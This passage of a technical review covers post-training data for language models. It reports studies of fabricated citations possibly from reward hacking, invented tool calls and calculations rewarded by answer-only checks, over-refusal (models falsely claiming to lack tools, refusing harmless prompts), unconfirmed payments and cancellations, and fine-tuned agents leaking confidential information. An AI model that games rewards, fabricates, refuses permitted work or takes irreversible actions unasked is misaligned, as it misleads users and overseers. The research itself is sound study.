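| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
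| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

The largest increase in citations came from fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference training. DPO added roughly 20 points, and the last stage added almost nothing. Fabrication followed a similar pattern. On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from 5% in the base models to 57% in the final ones. Part of this difference arises because base models rarely cite anything and so have few chances to invent a source.

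In another test, Naboulsi kept the models fixed and changed the prompt. Asking for at least two citations raised the post-trained models' fabrication rate from 34% to 74%. A prompt that asked for a similarly long answer without mentioning sources gave 45%, so length isn't the main reason for the increase. The gap between these two prompts was 28 points with a corrected procedure for checking citations and 13 with the procedure registered in advance.

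Naboulsi concludes that a possible but unproven explanation is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a stand-in for quality while actual quality gets worse. Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same result, because a model asked for two citations when it has learned no suitable source can comply only by inventing them. Each stage of training also changes much more than citations, so comparing stages can't show which examples or rewards were responsible.

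Some developers design their rewards expecting models to exploit simple ones. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards a search agent when its cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. An agent could earn that reward by citing everything it retrieved, so a second score penalises irrelevant citations.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) scores citations claim by claim. For a claim with a citation, one score $r$ measures whether the source supports it and another, $p$, whether the source is relevant. The claim's total is

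$$F_1 = \frac{2rp}{r+p}.$$

A factual claim that needs a source but has none gets $r = 0$, which makes its total zero. An irrelevant source also makes the total zero, so adding one to an unsourced claim doesn't raise the score. A sentence that needs no citation gets full marks without one, which removes the incentive to put a citation on every line. But each claim gets only one relevance verdict for all its cited passages, so several useless sources may go unpenalized if they are cited alongside a good one.

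## Tool-use traces

A tool-use trace records a whole task, including each call the model makes, what the tool returns and what the model does next. Suppose a user asks an office assistant to cancel Friday's budget meeting. The prompt lists two tools, one that finds events and one that deletes them. The model calls the first with Friday's date, and the tool returns one event with the identifier 417. The model requests confirmation, the user agrees, and the model calls the second tool with 417. The tool returns a success message, and the model confirms the cancellation to the user.

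Other traces of the same job could teach different habits. The model might delete the event without asking, or try again after its first call fails. It might write its calls as JSON or as Python code. If the prompt offered only a weather tool, the model should call nothing and explain why.

The format of a call can distort what a test measures. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) tested Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Phi-4-mini scored 0% because BFCL's software couldn't find a call in any of its answers. A more lenient reading of the same answers gave 24.7%. After fine-tuning on traces, the model scored 74.5%, so about a third of the apparent gain came from format.

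### Text the model didn't write

In the calendar trace, the model wrote the calls and the question, but the calendar wrote the event's details. A developer has to decide whether the loss should cover both. With a weight $m_t$ on each token, the fine-tuning loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t = 1$ for the model's own tokens and $m_t = \lambda$ for the tool's. With $\lambda = 0$, the usual choice, the model still reads the tool's output and learns how to respond to it, but doesn't learn to produce it. *AgentMath* (2025) sets the weight to zero so that its model won't memorise the results of calculations. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the same rule for reinforcement learning and warns that breaking it trains a model to predict a search engine's output as if that were the model's own choice.

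*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) questions the rule. It compares $\lambda = 0$ with $\lambda = 1$ on 50,000 terminal traces, in which the terminal's output makes up about 45% of the tokens. The choice changed how two sizes of Qwen3 explored during later reinforcement learning. The models that had also trained on the output gained more from reinforcement learning that included a small loss for predicting terminal output. Predicting the result of a command may teach a model about commands, so the best $\lambda$ may depend on what training comes next.

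About 5% of the fine-tuning traces in *ToolRLA* (2026) show a model calling a tool that doesn't exist, reading the error message and then choosing a valid tool. The system also lists the valid tools in every prompt and checks each name before running a call. After reinforcement learning, invented calls fell from about 8% to under 1%, but the drop doesn't show how much the recovery traces contributed. Such traces could also do harm, because the mistaken call is part of the model's own text and an ordinary loss makes it more likely. A developer can avoid this by setting $m_t = 0$ for the mistaken call and keeping the recovery in the loss.

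Giving tool output zero weight in the loss works only if the data marks which text came from a tool. If a mathematics answer contains code and its output as one block of text, the model is trained to write the output as well as the code. In use, software normally stops the model after a tool call and inserts the real result. If no tool is connected, the model can continue and write the result itself.

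### Imagined calculations in Tülu 3

NuminaMath, one of Tülu 3's mathematics data sets, makes up 6.8% of the model's fine-tuning mixture, or about 64,000 examples. Murray and colleagues found that 65% of NuminaMath's answers use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python when it answers a user, so it may write the code and then invent the output.

The prompts contain a strong cue for this habit. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of NuminaMath's prompts but only 0.07% of those in the other mathematics sets. If the other sets together have $k$ times as many examples as NuminaMath, the chance that a mathematics prompt with LaTeX comes from NuminaMath is

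$$P(\text{NuminaMath} \mid \text{LaTeX}) = \frac{0.23}{0.23 + 0.0007k}.$$

With the illustrative value $k = 4$, this is 99%, compared with only 16% for a prompt without LaTeX. A prompt with LaTeX therefore almost certainly comes from the slice, even though most NuminaMath prompts don't contain LaTeX.

To test the cue, Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems from MetaMathQA, another mathematics collection, without changing their meaning. In one problem about a sequence, for example, they put dollar signs around each number and a LaTeX command at the start. The added LaTeX raised Tülu 3's use of sympy by 50% and lowered its accuracy, because the outputs it imagined were often wrong.

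The habit survived DPO and the final stage of reinforcement learning, which included mathematics problems with checkable answers, possibly because the reward depends only on the final answer. An invented calculation that happens to end in the right number therefore gets full reward. The team also tracked three other habits from fine-tuning through the later stages. Some grew stronger and others weaker, with no clear pattern, but they generally didn't disappear.

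The behaviour closely matches the data, but the team's retraining experiments covered other habits, so nobody has confirmed that removing NuminaMath's code would stop this one. The drop in accuracy is also harder to interpret than the drop in the earlier logic test, which used Qwen2 as a comparison. This test had no such comparison, so some of the drop could be due to the LaTeX making the problems harder to read.

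### When reward increases invented calls

Reinforcement learning can make a model invent tools much more often. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of tool tasks called SynTool and measured how often it used tools it shouldn't. They wrote requests that each required a particular tool from a set of 296. In one test the model had no tools, and the user asked for the missing tool by name. In the other it had only an unsuitable tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A judging model counted an answer as a failure if it used the unsuitable tool or invented one.

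| Model | Failures, no tool | Failures, unsuitable tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason in writing, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Invented tool use increased along with reward during training. The model's score on BFCL's longer conversations also improved, from 13.6% to 23.5%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

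Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reasoning, since the two training runs differed only in whether the model had to reason before calling a tool. But reward also rose almost four times as much in the run with reasoning, so that run may have changed the model more in every respect. Comparing the two runs at equal reward would help separate these explanations.

Other experiments offer some support for the role of reasoning. Training on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also raised both failure rates. Turning on Qwen3-32B's written reasoning, which doesn't change its weights, raised its failure rate from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tool and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an unsuitable one. These increases are small compared with the jump from 34.8% to 90.2%, so reasoning at the time of use can't explain most of that jump.

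The tests may also encourage tool calls. The system prompt for reasoning models in the unsuitable-tool test instructs them to think first and then call functions, and a user who asks for a tool by name implies that it exists. This could raise all the rates, but it wouldn't explain why training raised them further on the same tests.

The DPO repair used pairs that favoured admitting that a tool was missing over making it up. Other pairs favoured a correct call over an evasive refusal, to keep the model from becoming passive. Failures fell by more than a quarter, but the model lost about half of the reward it had gained. Instructing the model not to use tools that weren't provided lowered failures when no tool was available only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

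### Learning to decline

Traces can also teach the opposite error. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 21,000 traces, some from a simulated office with a calendar, a mailbox and a task list, and about 15,000 from public collections. The public traces included 1,751 with stock refusals, such as a claim to have no access to a suitable tool. After training, the model's accuracy on BFCL's standard calls fell from 88.0% to 31.4%.

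On 400 simple questions about Python functions, the original model always made a tool call. The fine-tuned model made none on 374 of them, and in 255 of those it claimed not to have the tool it had been given. It still completed over 99% of the office tasks, so testing on those tasks alone would not have revealed the problem.

The table compares versions of the training data. "Correct declines" are BFCL questions where no offered function fits and the model calls none. The last column counts payments, cancellations and refunds the model made without confirmation across 547 tasks in a simulated online shop.

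| Training data | Correct calls | Correct declines | Unconfirmed shop actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.0% | 88.8% | 7 |
| Public traces with stock refusals | 31.4% | 95.8% | 37 |
| Stock refusals removed | 84.8% | 75.0% | 24 |
| Removed, plus declines when a tool is missing | 87.0% | 75.0% | 42 |
| Removed, plus declines when a similar tool is offered | 86.7% | 89.6% | 64 |
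| Removed, with effects described and some tools renamed | 85.5% | 75.0% | 19 |

Removing the refusals restored most of the tool calls but made the model worse at declining to make one. Every remaining public trace contained a call, so the model always called a tool when a request resembled one on offer. For instance, when asked about compound interest, it called a mortgage calculator.

Adding examples of declining helped only when the examples offered a related tool that couldn't do the job. In one version, the team removed the necessary tool from some office tasks and trained the model to say what was missing. Correct declines on BFCL didn't change, because BFCL always offers a function that looks plausible. In another version, 1,500 examples offered an unsuitable tool on the same topic, and correct declines recovered fully. Counting the traces that end without a call wouldn't distinguish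 these two versions, so a developer also needs to know why each call was absent.

### Asking before acting

The last column of the table covers a separate habit, confirming actions before taking them. In the office traces, the model asks before it deletes an event or sends an email, and the system prompt requires it to confirm any irreversible action. The original model broke this rule 94 times in 498 office tasks. After training on the traces, including those with stock refusals, it never broke the rule.

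The habit didn't carry over to the shop, whose tools never appear in the training data. Unconfirmed actions there rose from 7 to 37, or to 24 with the stock refusals removed. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to associate the habit with the names of the office tools rather than with the irreversible effects of using them.

They tested this by writing each tool's effects into its description and renaming the office tools in a third of the office traces. Unconfirmed actions in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, and the reduction in rule violations could be due to chance. The share of purchases the model completed with confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. The team thinks two alternative sets of names provided too little variety, which is plausible but unproven. Training may also have made the model quicker to act in general.

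The examples with a similar but unsuitable tool had a side effect that fits this second explanation. They taught the model to call a tool when it fits and decline when it doesn't, with no step in between for asking the user. Unconfirmed actions rose to 64, and success on refunds for delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%.

Three other small models made 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed shop actions before training and 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. These increases are weaker evidence than they look, because the untrained models completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks, so they had fewer opportunities to pay or cancel without asking. The study tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may generalise better.

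### Refusals and leaks after harmless traces

Fine-tuning on tool-use traces can weaken a model's safety even when every task in them is harmless. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary web-browsing or coding tasks, then gave them both ordinary and harmful tasks.

| Model and type of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
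|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% to 22.4% | 23.8% to 61.9% | 31.8% to 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5% to 17.0% | 27.0% to 54.0% | 3.2% to 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0% to 7.3% | 14.3% to 57.1% | 3.2% to 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% to 70.2% | 30.1% to 42.0% | 40.1% to 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% to 83.9% | 50.2% to 77.8% | 19.9% to 3.2% |

Training can increase the share of harmful tasks a model completes by making it refuse less often or by making it better at finishing tasks. Llama's completion rate rose by 38 points while its refusal rate fell by 24, so at least 14 points of the increase must come from tasks that it previously tried and failed to finish. Qwen2.5 refused more often after training, so greater skill accounts for its whole increase. A developer who tracked only refusals would have thought that Qwen2.5 had become safer.

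Where refusals fell, the first words of the answers also changed. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals in the web test began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model was much more likely to begin by carrying out the task. When the team forced answers to begin with "I can't", the model refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks also fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The model could evidently still continue a refusal, so fine-tuning may have mainly changed how it starts an answer.

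Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 harmless traces written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dixit tested the model before and after fine-tuning with Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment suite, using a fictional situation where the model might leak confidential information. The original model leaked in 4.6% of 1,000 runs, and the fine-tuned model leaked in 15.5%.

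Two comparisons help explain the increase. Fine-tuning on traces that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for the same tasks, from the same instructions, led to a leaking rate of 11.0%, and fine-tuning on a sample of similar size from ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset, led to 7.3%. All the fine-tuned models did worse on broad safety benchmarks by similar amounts, so a general loss of safety doesn't explain why their leaking rates differed. But all the runs for each model used a single prompt, and different wording might change the gaps.

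Tool content by itself seems to explain little of the leaking. ToolACE is full of tool calls, yet it raised the rate by only 2.7 points, compared with 10.9 for Gemini's traces. But the two datasets also differ in tasks and format, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tool use.

The absence of refusals is a better explanation for the results of Hahm and colleagues. Training a model only on requests it should carry out doesn't teach it when to refuse. This explanation fits leaking less well, because that test measures what a model does in pursuit of a goal, not whether it refuses a harmful request. It also doesn't explain the gap between the two sets of traces that Dixit had Gemini and Claude write, since both consist of harmless tasks carried to completion.

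The author model probably explains part of the leaking. Changing the author from Gemini to Claude lowered the rate by 4.5 points, though the uncertainty intervals nearly overlap. Even with Claude as the author, the rate was still 6.4 points above the original model's. The author model also determined the tools, their arguments and the order of the calls, any of which could matter. A later section covers the traits that an author model can pass on.

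Tool training can reduce safety even when a model learns from traces it writes itself, as in reinforcement learning. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that searches by Qwen and Llama models became less safe under some conditions after reinforcement learning.

Separating the three explanations would require training on the same tasks with and without tool calls, with and without refusals, and with different authors. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes AgentAlign, which already trains on refusals of harmful requests alongside tool-use traces for harmless ones.

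## Safety examples

Training on harmless tool-use traces can weaken a model's refusals, and developers often respond by adding safety examples to the mixture. The simplest kind pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Another gives an ordinary answer to a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example "How do I blow up a balloon?" After training on safety examples, one of their models declined to answer it on the grounds that someone might get hurt.

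### Two errors to measure

Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it declines. Either figure alone can mislead, since a model that refuses everything has zero harmful compliance.

Measured over-refusal also depends on which harmless prompts are in the test. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026), Llama 3 8B refused 4.5% of ordinary harmless prompts but 20% to 22% of harmless prompts that looked like attempts to trick it. The test prompts may also be too similar to the training data. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 100 prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and measured over-refusal on 150 others from the same collection. The over-refusal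 rates were all below 15%, but they might be higher on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in other ways.

Refusals can be hard to recognise. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tested a small Brazilian Portuguese model on 218 harmful requests, and an automatic check found no refusal in six of the answers. When the team read those six, they found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real failure. Kim and Kim worried about the opposite mistake, counting a grudging or partial answer as help. Their judging model had to separate these from full answers, and it agreed well with human raters.

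### Refusals with and without look-alikes

Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of training on refusals alone. They took 5,000 disguised harmful requests, sampled 64 answers to each from the model they meant to train, and kept the requests that drew both harmful and safe answers. For each one, they used one of the model's own safe answers as the training target. One version of the data contained the half of the requests that the model answered harmfully most often, and another contained a random half. Mixed versions used the same harmful requests in the same order, alternating with harmless look-alikes that the model had answered.

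The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The look-alike figures come from two test sets.

| Training data | Harmful compliance | Look-alikes refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 28–32% | 4.7% |
| Hardest harmful requests | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% |
| Hardest, mixed 1:1 with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% |
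| Random harmful requests | 3.1% | 74–79% | 35.7% |
| Random, mixed 1:1 with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30–40% | 16.7% |

Training on ordinary prompts barely changed over-refusal, so the refusals in the training data caused most of the increase, not fine-tuning in general. Mixing in harmless look-alikes reversed much of that increase. A smaller Llama went from refusing 90–94% of look-alikes to refusing 52–72%. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 2 to 6 percentage points on the test in the table. On a second safety test, the 8B model trained on the random mixed version complied with 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 3.2% for the original model, so the mixture eliminated the safety benefit on that test. The team tested two models from one family and trained each version once.

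Simple counting suggests why look-alikes help. Suppose a feature such as a role-play framing appears in a share $a$ of the $N_r$ requests that the data refuses and in a share $b$ of the $N_a$ requests that it answers. Then

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{feature}) = \frac{aN_r}{aN_r + bN_a}.$$

If a dataset has 1,000 refused requests, 90% of which have the feature, and 1,000 ordinary answered requests, 1% of which have it, then 99% of the requests with the feature are refused. With 10,000 ordinary requests, the figure is still 90%. If 1,000 look-alikes replace the ordinary requests and 90% of them have the feature, the figure falls to 50%, and the model has to use something else to tell the two groups apart. Gupta and colleagues chose look-alikes for much the same reason. They didn't try mixing the harmful requests with ordinary prompts instead, so their experiment doesn't measure how much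 better look-alikes are than ordinary prompts.

### The share of general data

Ordinary data can also reduce over-refusal, at least when the rest of the data consists mostly of refusals. Before its safety training, the Manacá model refused 1% to 3% of harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues fine-tuned it on refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and general instruction data. When they raised the number of refusals to 1,539 but kept the number of general examples at 200, over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Either the added refusals or the smaller share of general data, which fell from about 49% of the mixture to 10.6%, could have caused the increase.

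The next version kept the 1,539 refusals but increased the number of general examples to 1,700, and over-refusal fell to 23.5%. The model still refused some requests about helping others, such as a friend in crisis. A third version added answers to such requests, nearly doubling the number of helpful examples, and over-refusal fell to 11.8%.

The team then fixed the refusals at 1,539 and the helpful answers at 280 and varied only the general data, from 10% to 60% of the mixture. The table gives the results as counts. The count of 5 at 30% is calculated from a combined score the team reports, and the last column is calculated from the fixed number of other examples.

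| General data | Harmful requests refused, of 16 | Harmless requests refused, of 34 | Training examples, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 | 2,020 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 | 2,600 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 | 3,030 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 | 3,640 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 | 4,550 |

The drop from 11 refused requests to 2 is probably real. The rise at 60% is only two requests, which is too small a difference to mean much. The third version described above was trained on data with almost the same composition as the 50% run's, yet it refused 4 harmless requests, as many as the 60% run. Menezes and colleagues recommend 40% but call for larger tests before anyone relies on it. They tested the third version on a larger set, where it refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests and 97.2% of 218 harmful ones.

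As the general share rose in the scan, the data set more than doubled in size, which meant more training steps, and refusals fell from 76% of the examples to 34%. The result might therefore depend on the amount of general data or the length of training. Keeping the size fixed would have required removing refusals, which would have been another change.

The Manacá team trained an earlier model with DPO on preference pairs that set a refusal against the model's own harmful answer. By the end of training, the model ranked the refusal first almost every time, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall almost to zero while the model's most likely first words are still those of a harmful answer.

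### Why results on harmless data differ

Harmless data reduced over-refusal in both of these studies, while harmless tool-use traces made some models comply with harmful requests more often. The two findings are compatible because harmless examples make a model more likely to answer in both cases. This corrects over-refusal when refusals make up most of the new data, but it weakens the model's existing tendency to refuse when the new data has no refusals.

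The starting model matters for the same reason. Before its safety training, Manacá refused almost no requests, so it had little refusal behavior to lose. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on tasks such as mathematics and translation. The models then generally complied with more harmful requests, and the increase was larger at a higher learning rate.

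The kind of harmless data also determines which over-refusals it can fix. By the counting argument above, adding ordinary requests makes refusals rarer overall, but a suspicious-looking feature remains almost as strong a cue for refusal as before. Over-refusal could then disappear on a test of ordinary prompts but change little on a test of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### More safety examples, worse safety

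Adding refusals doesn't always reduce harmful compliance either. The *DataRx* experiments added one safety example from a public collection (BeaverTails or Aegis) for every hundred task examples. The table shows harmful compliance averaged over seven tasks and three safety tests.

| Safety examples | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
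| BeaverTails, refusals spread over topics | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, longest answers | 53.7% | 57.3% | 83.1% |
| Aegis, refusals spread over topics | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Training on random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's harmful compliance, while training on the same number from Aegis cut it by more than half. The team attributes the increase to noisy examples in BeaverTails. The results for the longest answers fit this explanation, because they show that even Aegis contains examples that make the model less safe. Refusals are usually short, so choosing the longest answers probably selects many that aren't refusals.

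The effect of topics is hard to isolate here. On BeaverTails, spreading the examples evenly over types of harm gave much better results than choosing them at random, but the even-spread method first discards answers that aren't refusals. On Aegis, where random choice already worked, the even-spread method lowered Llama's harmful compliance by only 1.5 points and Qwen's by 8.

DataRx itself looks for examples that teach the model something it doesn't already do. It first averages the model's internal activations over 100 refusals of harmful requests, giving a centre $C_r^l$ at each layer $l$, and over 100 harmful answers to similar requests, giving $C_c^l$. A request with its answer, $d$, has activations $h^l(d)$ and the score

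$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^l(d), C_r^l\big) - \cos\big(h^l(d), C_c^l\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. The score is high when the activations resemble those for refusals. For each safety example, DataRx subtracts the score of the model's own answer from the score of the example's answer, and it keeps the examples with the largest difference. An example of a request that the model already refuses scores near zero.

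A simpler experiment supports choosing training requests that the model handles badly. The team split harmful requests from Aegis into those a model already refused and those it answered harmfully, and paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on the requests answered harmfully lowered harmful compliance more than training on those already refused. Choosing requests this way can also make models refuse more harmless requests. In the mixed versions of Gupta and colleagues' data, models trained on the hardest requests had lower harmful compliance than models trained on random ones, but they refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones 11 to 19 points more often.

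When models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, increasing the share of safety examples had no consistent effect. More BeaverTails data made safety worse. A little Aegis data greatly reduced harmful compliance, but adding more sometimes raised it again. When harmful compliance fell, over-refusal usually rose.

### The wording of a refusal

A typical refusal has a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason. Kim and Kim separated the two. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, keeping the requests the same in each run but rewriting the answers. The table shows harmful compliance by Llama 3.1 8B on two test sets.

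| Answers to harmful requests | Harmful compliance | XSTest look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 2%, 2% | 39% |
| Statement only | 3%, 2% | 48% |
| Reason, then statement | 2%, 4% | 60% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 4%, 5% | 80% |

Training on the reasons alone, without the statement, nearly doubled the share of harmless look-alike requests that the model answered. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 4 points on one test set and did not rise on the other. On four tests with disguised harmful requests, models trained on the reasons alone did about as well as those trained on both parts.

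The problem seems to come more from the statement's fixed place at the start than from its wording. When "Thank you for asking!" replaced the statement, the model still answered only 44% of look-alikes. With 15 different statements, it answered 55%. If every safety answer opens with the same words, the model can learn to produce them whenever a prompt looks risky and then continue with a refusal. A reason that names the requested action has to start differently for each request, so the model must take the request into account when choosing its first words.

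Safety examples can also fall short when models reason in writing before they answer. Zhang, Loye and colleagues fine-tuned such models on safe answers and the accompanying reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Harmful compliance in the 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 63% to 38%. In many examples, the reasoning included a rejection of the harmful request but also hesitation over some harmless-looking part of it, such as playing a character. By removing other faults, an automatic safety filter doubled the share of examples with this hesitation from 33% to 66%.

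In a test with data sets of equal size, also removing the hesitant examples cut harmful compliance from 45% to 21%. When the team instead told DeepSeek-R1 to assess the risk first and refuse without wavering, the resulting data lowered harmful compliance to 6.7% but raised over-refusal from 2.7% to 6.7%.

### When a topic or a question form becomes the cue

Tülu 3 refuses a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Murray and colleagues searched its fine-tuning data for "iPhone 13" and found several examples that decline to give technical details of the phone. These examples were apparently meant to protect confidential information, but the model learned to refuse questions about the phone.

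Kim and Kim deliberately planted a cue like this by adding the refusal statement only to training answers whose request contained a chosen word, one of five risky words such as "shoot" and "steal". When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while its answers to questions with the other words mostly held steady. Questions about money were an exception. The share answered fell from 60% to 36% when the chosen word was "money", but it also fell to 42% when a different word was chosen, so most of that drop did not come from the cue.

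Tülu 3 picked up a similar habit from CoCoNot, a collection of about 11,000 prompts used to train it to push back on a user's request or premise. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer is that he did not. After training, the model also denied correct attributions, such as Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod. These 250 examples make up less than 0.03% of the fine-tuning data, but if few other examples use the same form of question, the form alone predicts a denial.

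Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining. In one set of runs, they varied the number of corrections and added questions of the same form about true inventions, with proper answers. Removing corrections and adding these questions each made the model deny fewer true inventions. In a second set, they varied the corrections with and without the rest of CoCoNot. Leaving out the rest lowered the overall rate of denial, so those examples also contributed. In every run, the model still rejected more than 90% of false inventions. The runs covered only fine-tuning, and later training stages might change the result.

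Adding examples of true inventions may be the better fix, because the model can then no longer infer the answer from the form of the question. It has to recall whether the person invented the thing, which it can do only for facts it already knows.

The model denied fewer true inventions when Murray and colleagues put other exchanges before the question, even if those exchanges were also denials. The training examples had no earlier conversation, so the model may have learned to associate denial with standalone questions.

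If all the refusals in a mixture were in one language, refusing might also depend on that language. Tülu 3 gives much shorter answers to questions in Malay than to the same questions in English, which shows that a model can learn different habits for different languages. Menezes and colleagues used only Portuguese safety examples for training and testing, so their results don't show whether refusals carry over to other languages.

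### When style and safety become entangled

Harmless examples can teach a model the reverse cue, a feature that signals it should answer a request. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on 2,134 harmful requests, many of which ask for a format such as a list, both as written and with the words about format removed. Twenty-eight of the models complied more often when the format words were included.

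Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions in a single style, such as requests for lists or poems, made it comply with more harmful requests. Harmful compliance rose for requests in every style, but most sharply for those in the style of the training data. Training on varied styles raised it the least. In the harmless data, a request for a poem always gets a poem, so the model can learn to associate the style with answering.

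To fix this, the team added 50 safety examples to 10,000 styled instructions. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often Llama complied with harmful requests written in the training style.

| Style of the instructions | No safety examples | Safety examples in their original styles | Safety examples in the matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
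| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

For lists, safety examples in their original styles worked about as well as matching ones. Matching mattered most for poems and Shakespearean English. The original safety examples may have included many list requests but few requests for verse, which would explain the difference.

Matching safety examples probably add little risk that a model will refuse harmless requests for poems, because the data has only 50 refusals alongside 10,000 such requests. The quality of Llama's poems improved about as much with the matching examples as without any safety examples, although the main comparison didn't include a separate test of over-refusal.

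### Why "safety data included" is not enough

In the *DataRx* comparison, one Llama model complied with 4% of harmful requests and another with 59%, although safety examples made up 1% of the data for both. Neither the description "safety data included" nor the share of safety data would distinguish the two. A useful description would at least include separate counts of refused harmful requests and answered harmless requests that resemble them, along with their sources and the languages, styles and forms of question they cover. It would also include how the refusals are worded and whether anyone checked that they are refusals.

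The same safety data can have different effects on different models. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained several reasoning models on one set of examples in which every harmful request got the same short refusal, with no reasoning before it. Harmful compliance fell from 60% to 1.3% in Qwen3-14B. It stayed at 63% in a 7-billion-parameter model based on an earlier Qwen, while over-refusal rose from 0.8% to 10%.

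## Scale, share and repetition

A description such as "1% safety data" gives the safety data's share of the examples, but not how many safety examples there are, how long their answers are or how often the model trains on them. Changing one of these usually changes several others.

### Five measures of size

The simplest measure is the number of distinct examples, $n_s$ for slice $s$. Trained tokens are the tokens that count in the loss, so a slice whose answers average $\ell_s$ such tokens has $n_s\ell_s$ of them. A pass, or epoch, is one trip through the data. An optimizer step is one update of the model's weights, based on a batch of $B$ examples. With $e$ passes,

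$$\text{share of examples} = \frac{n_s}{\sum_k n_k}, \qquad \text{share of tokens} = \frac{n_s\ell_s}{\sum_k n_k\ell_k}, \qquad \text{steps} = \frac{e\sum_k n_k}{B}.$$

Suppose a training mixture has 100,000 examples, of which 10,000 are mathematics problems with 900-token answers. The other answers average 300 tokens. The developer trains for two passes in batches of 100, then adds 10,000 new mathematics problems and trains again.

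| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics examples | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Mathematics share of examples | 10% | 18% |
| Mathematics share of trained tokens | 25% | 40% |
| Other slices' share of trained tokens | 75% | 60% |
| Average answer length in tokens | 360 | 409 |
| Steps in two passes | 2,000 | 2,200 |

If the second model writes longer answers to ordinary questions, it may have learned this from the extra mathematics. But it also trained for more steps, and the short answers in the other slices had less weight. Copying the existing problems instead of adding new ones would give the same shares and steps, but the model would see each problem four times and no new ones. Stopping the second run at 2,000 steps would keep the steps equal but cut the passes over the data from 2 to 1.8.

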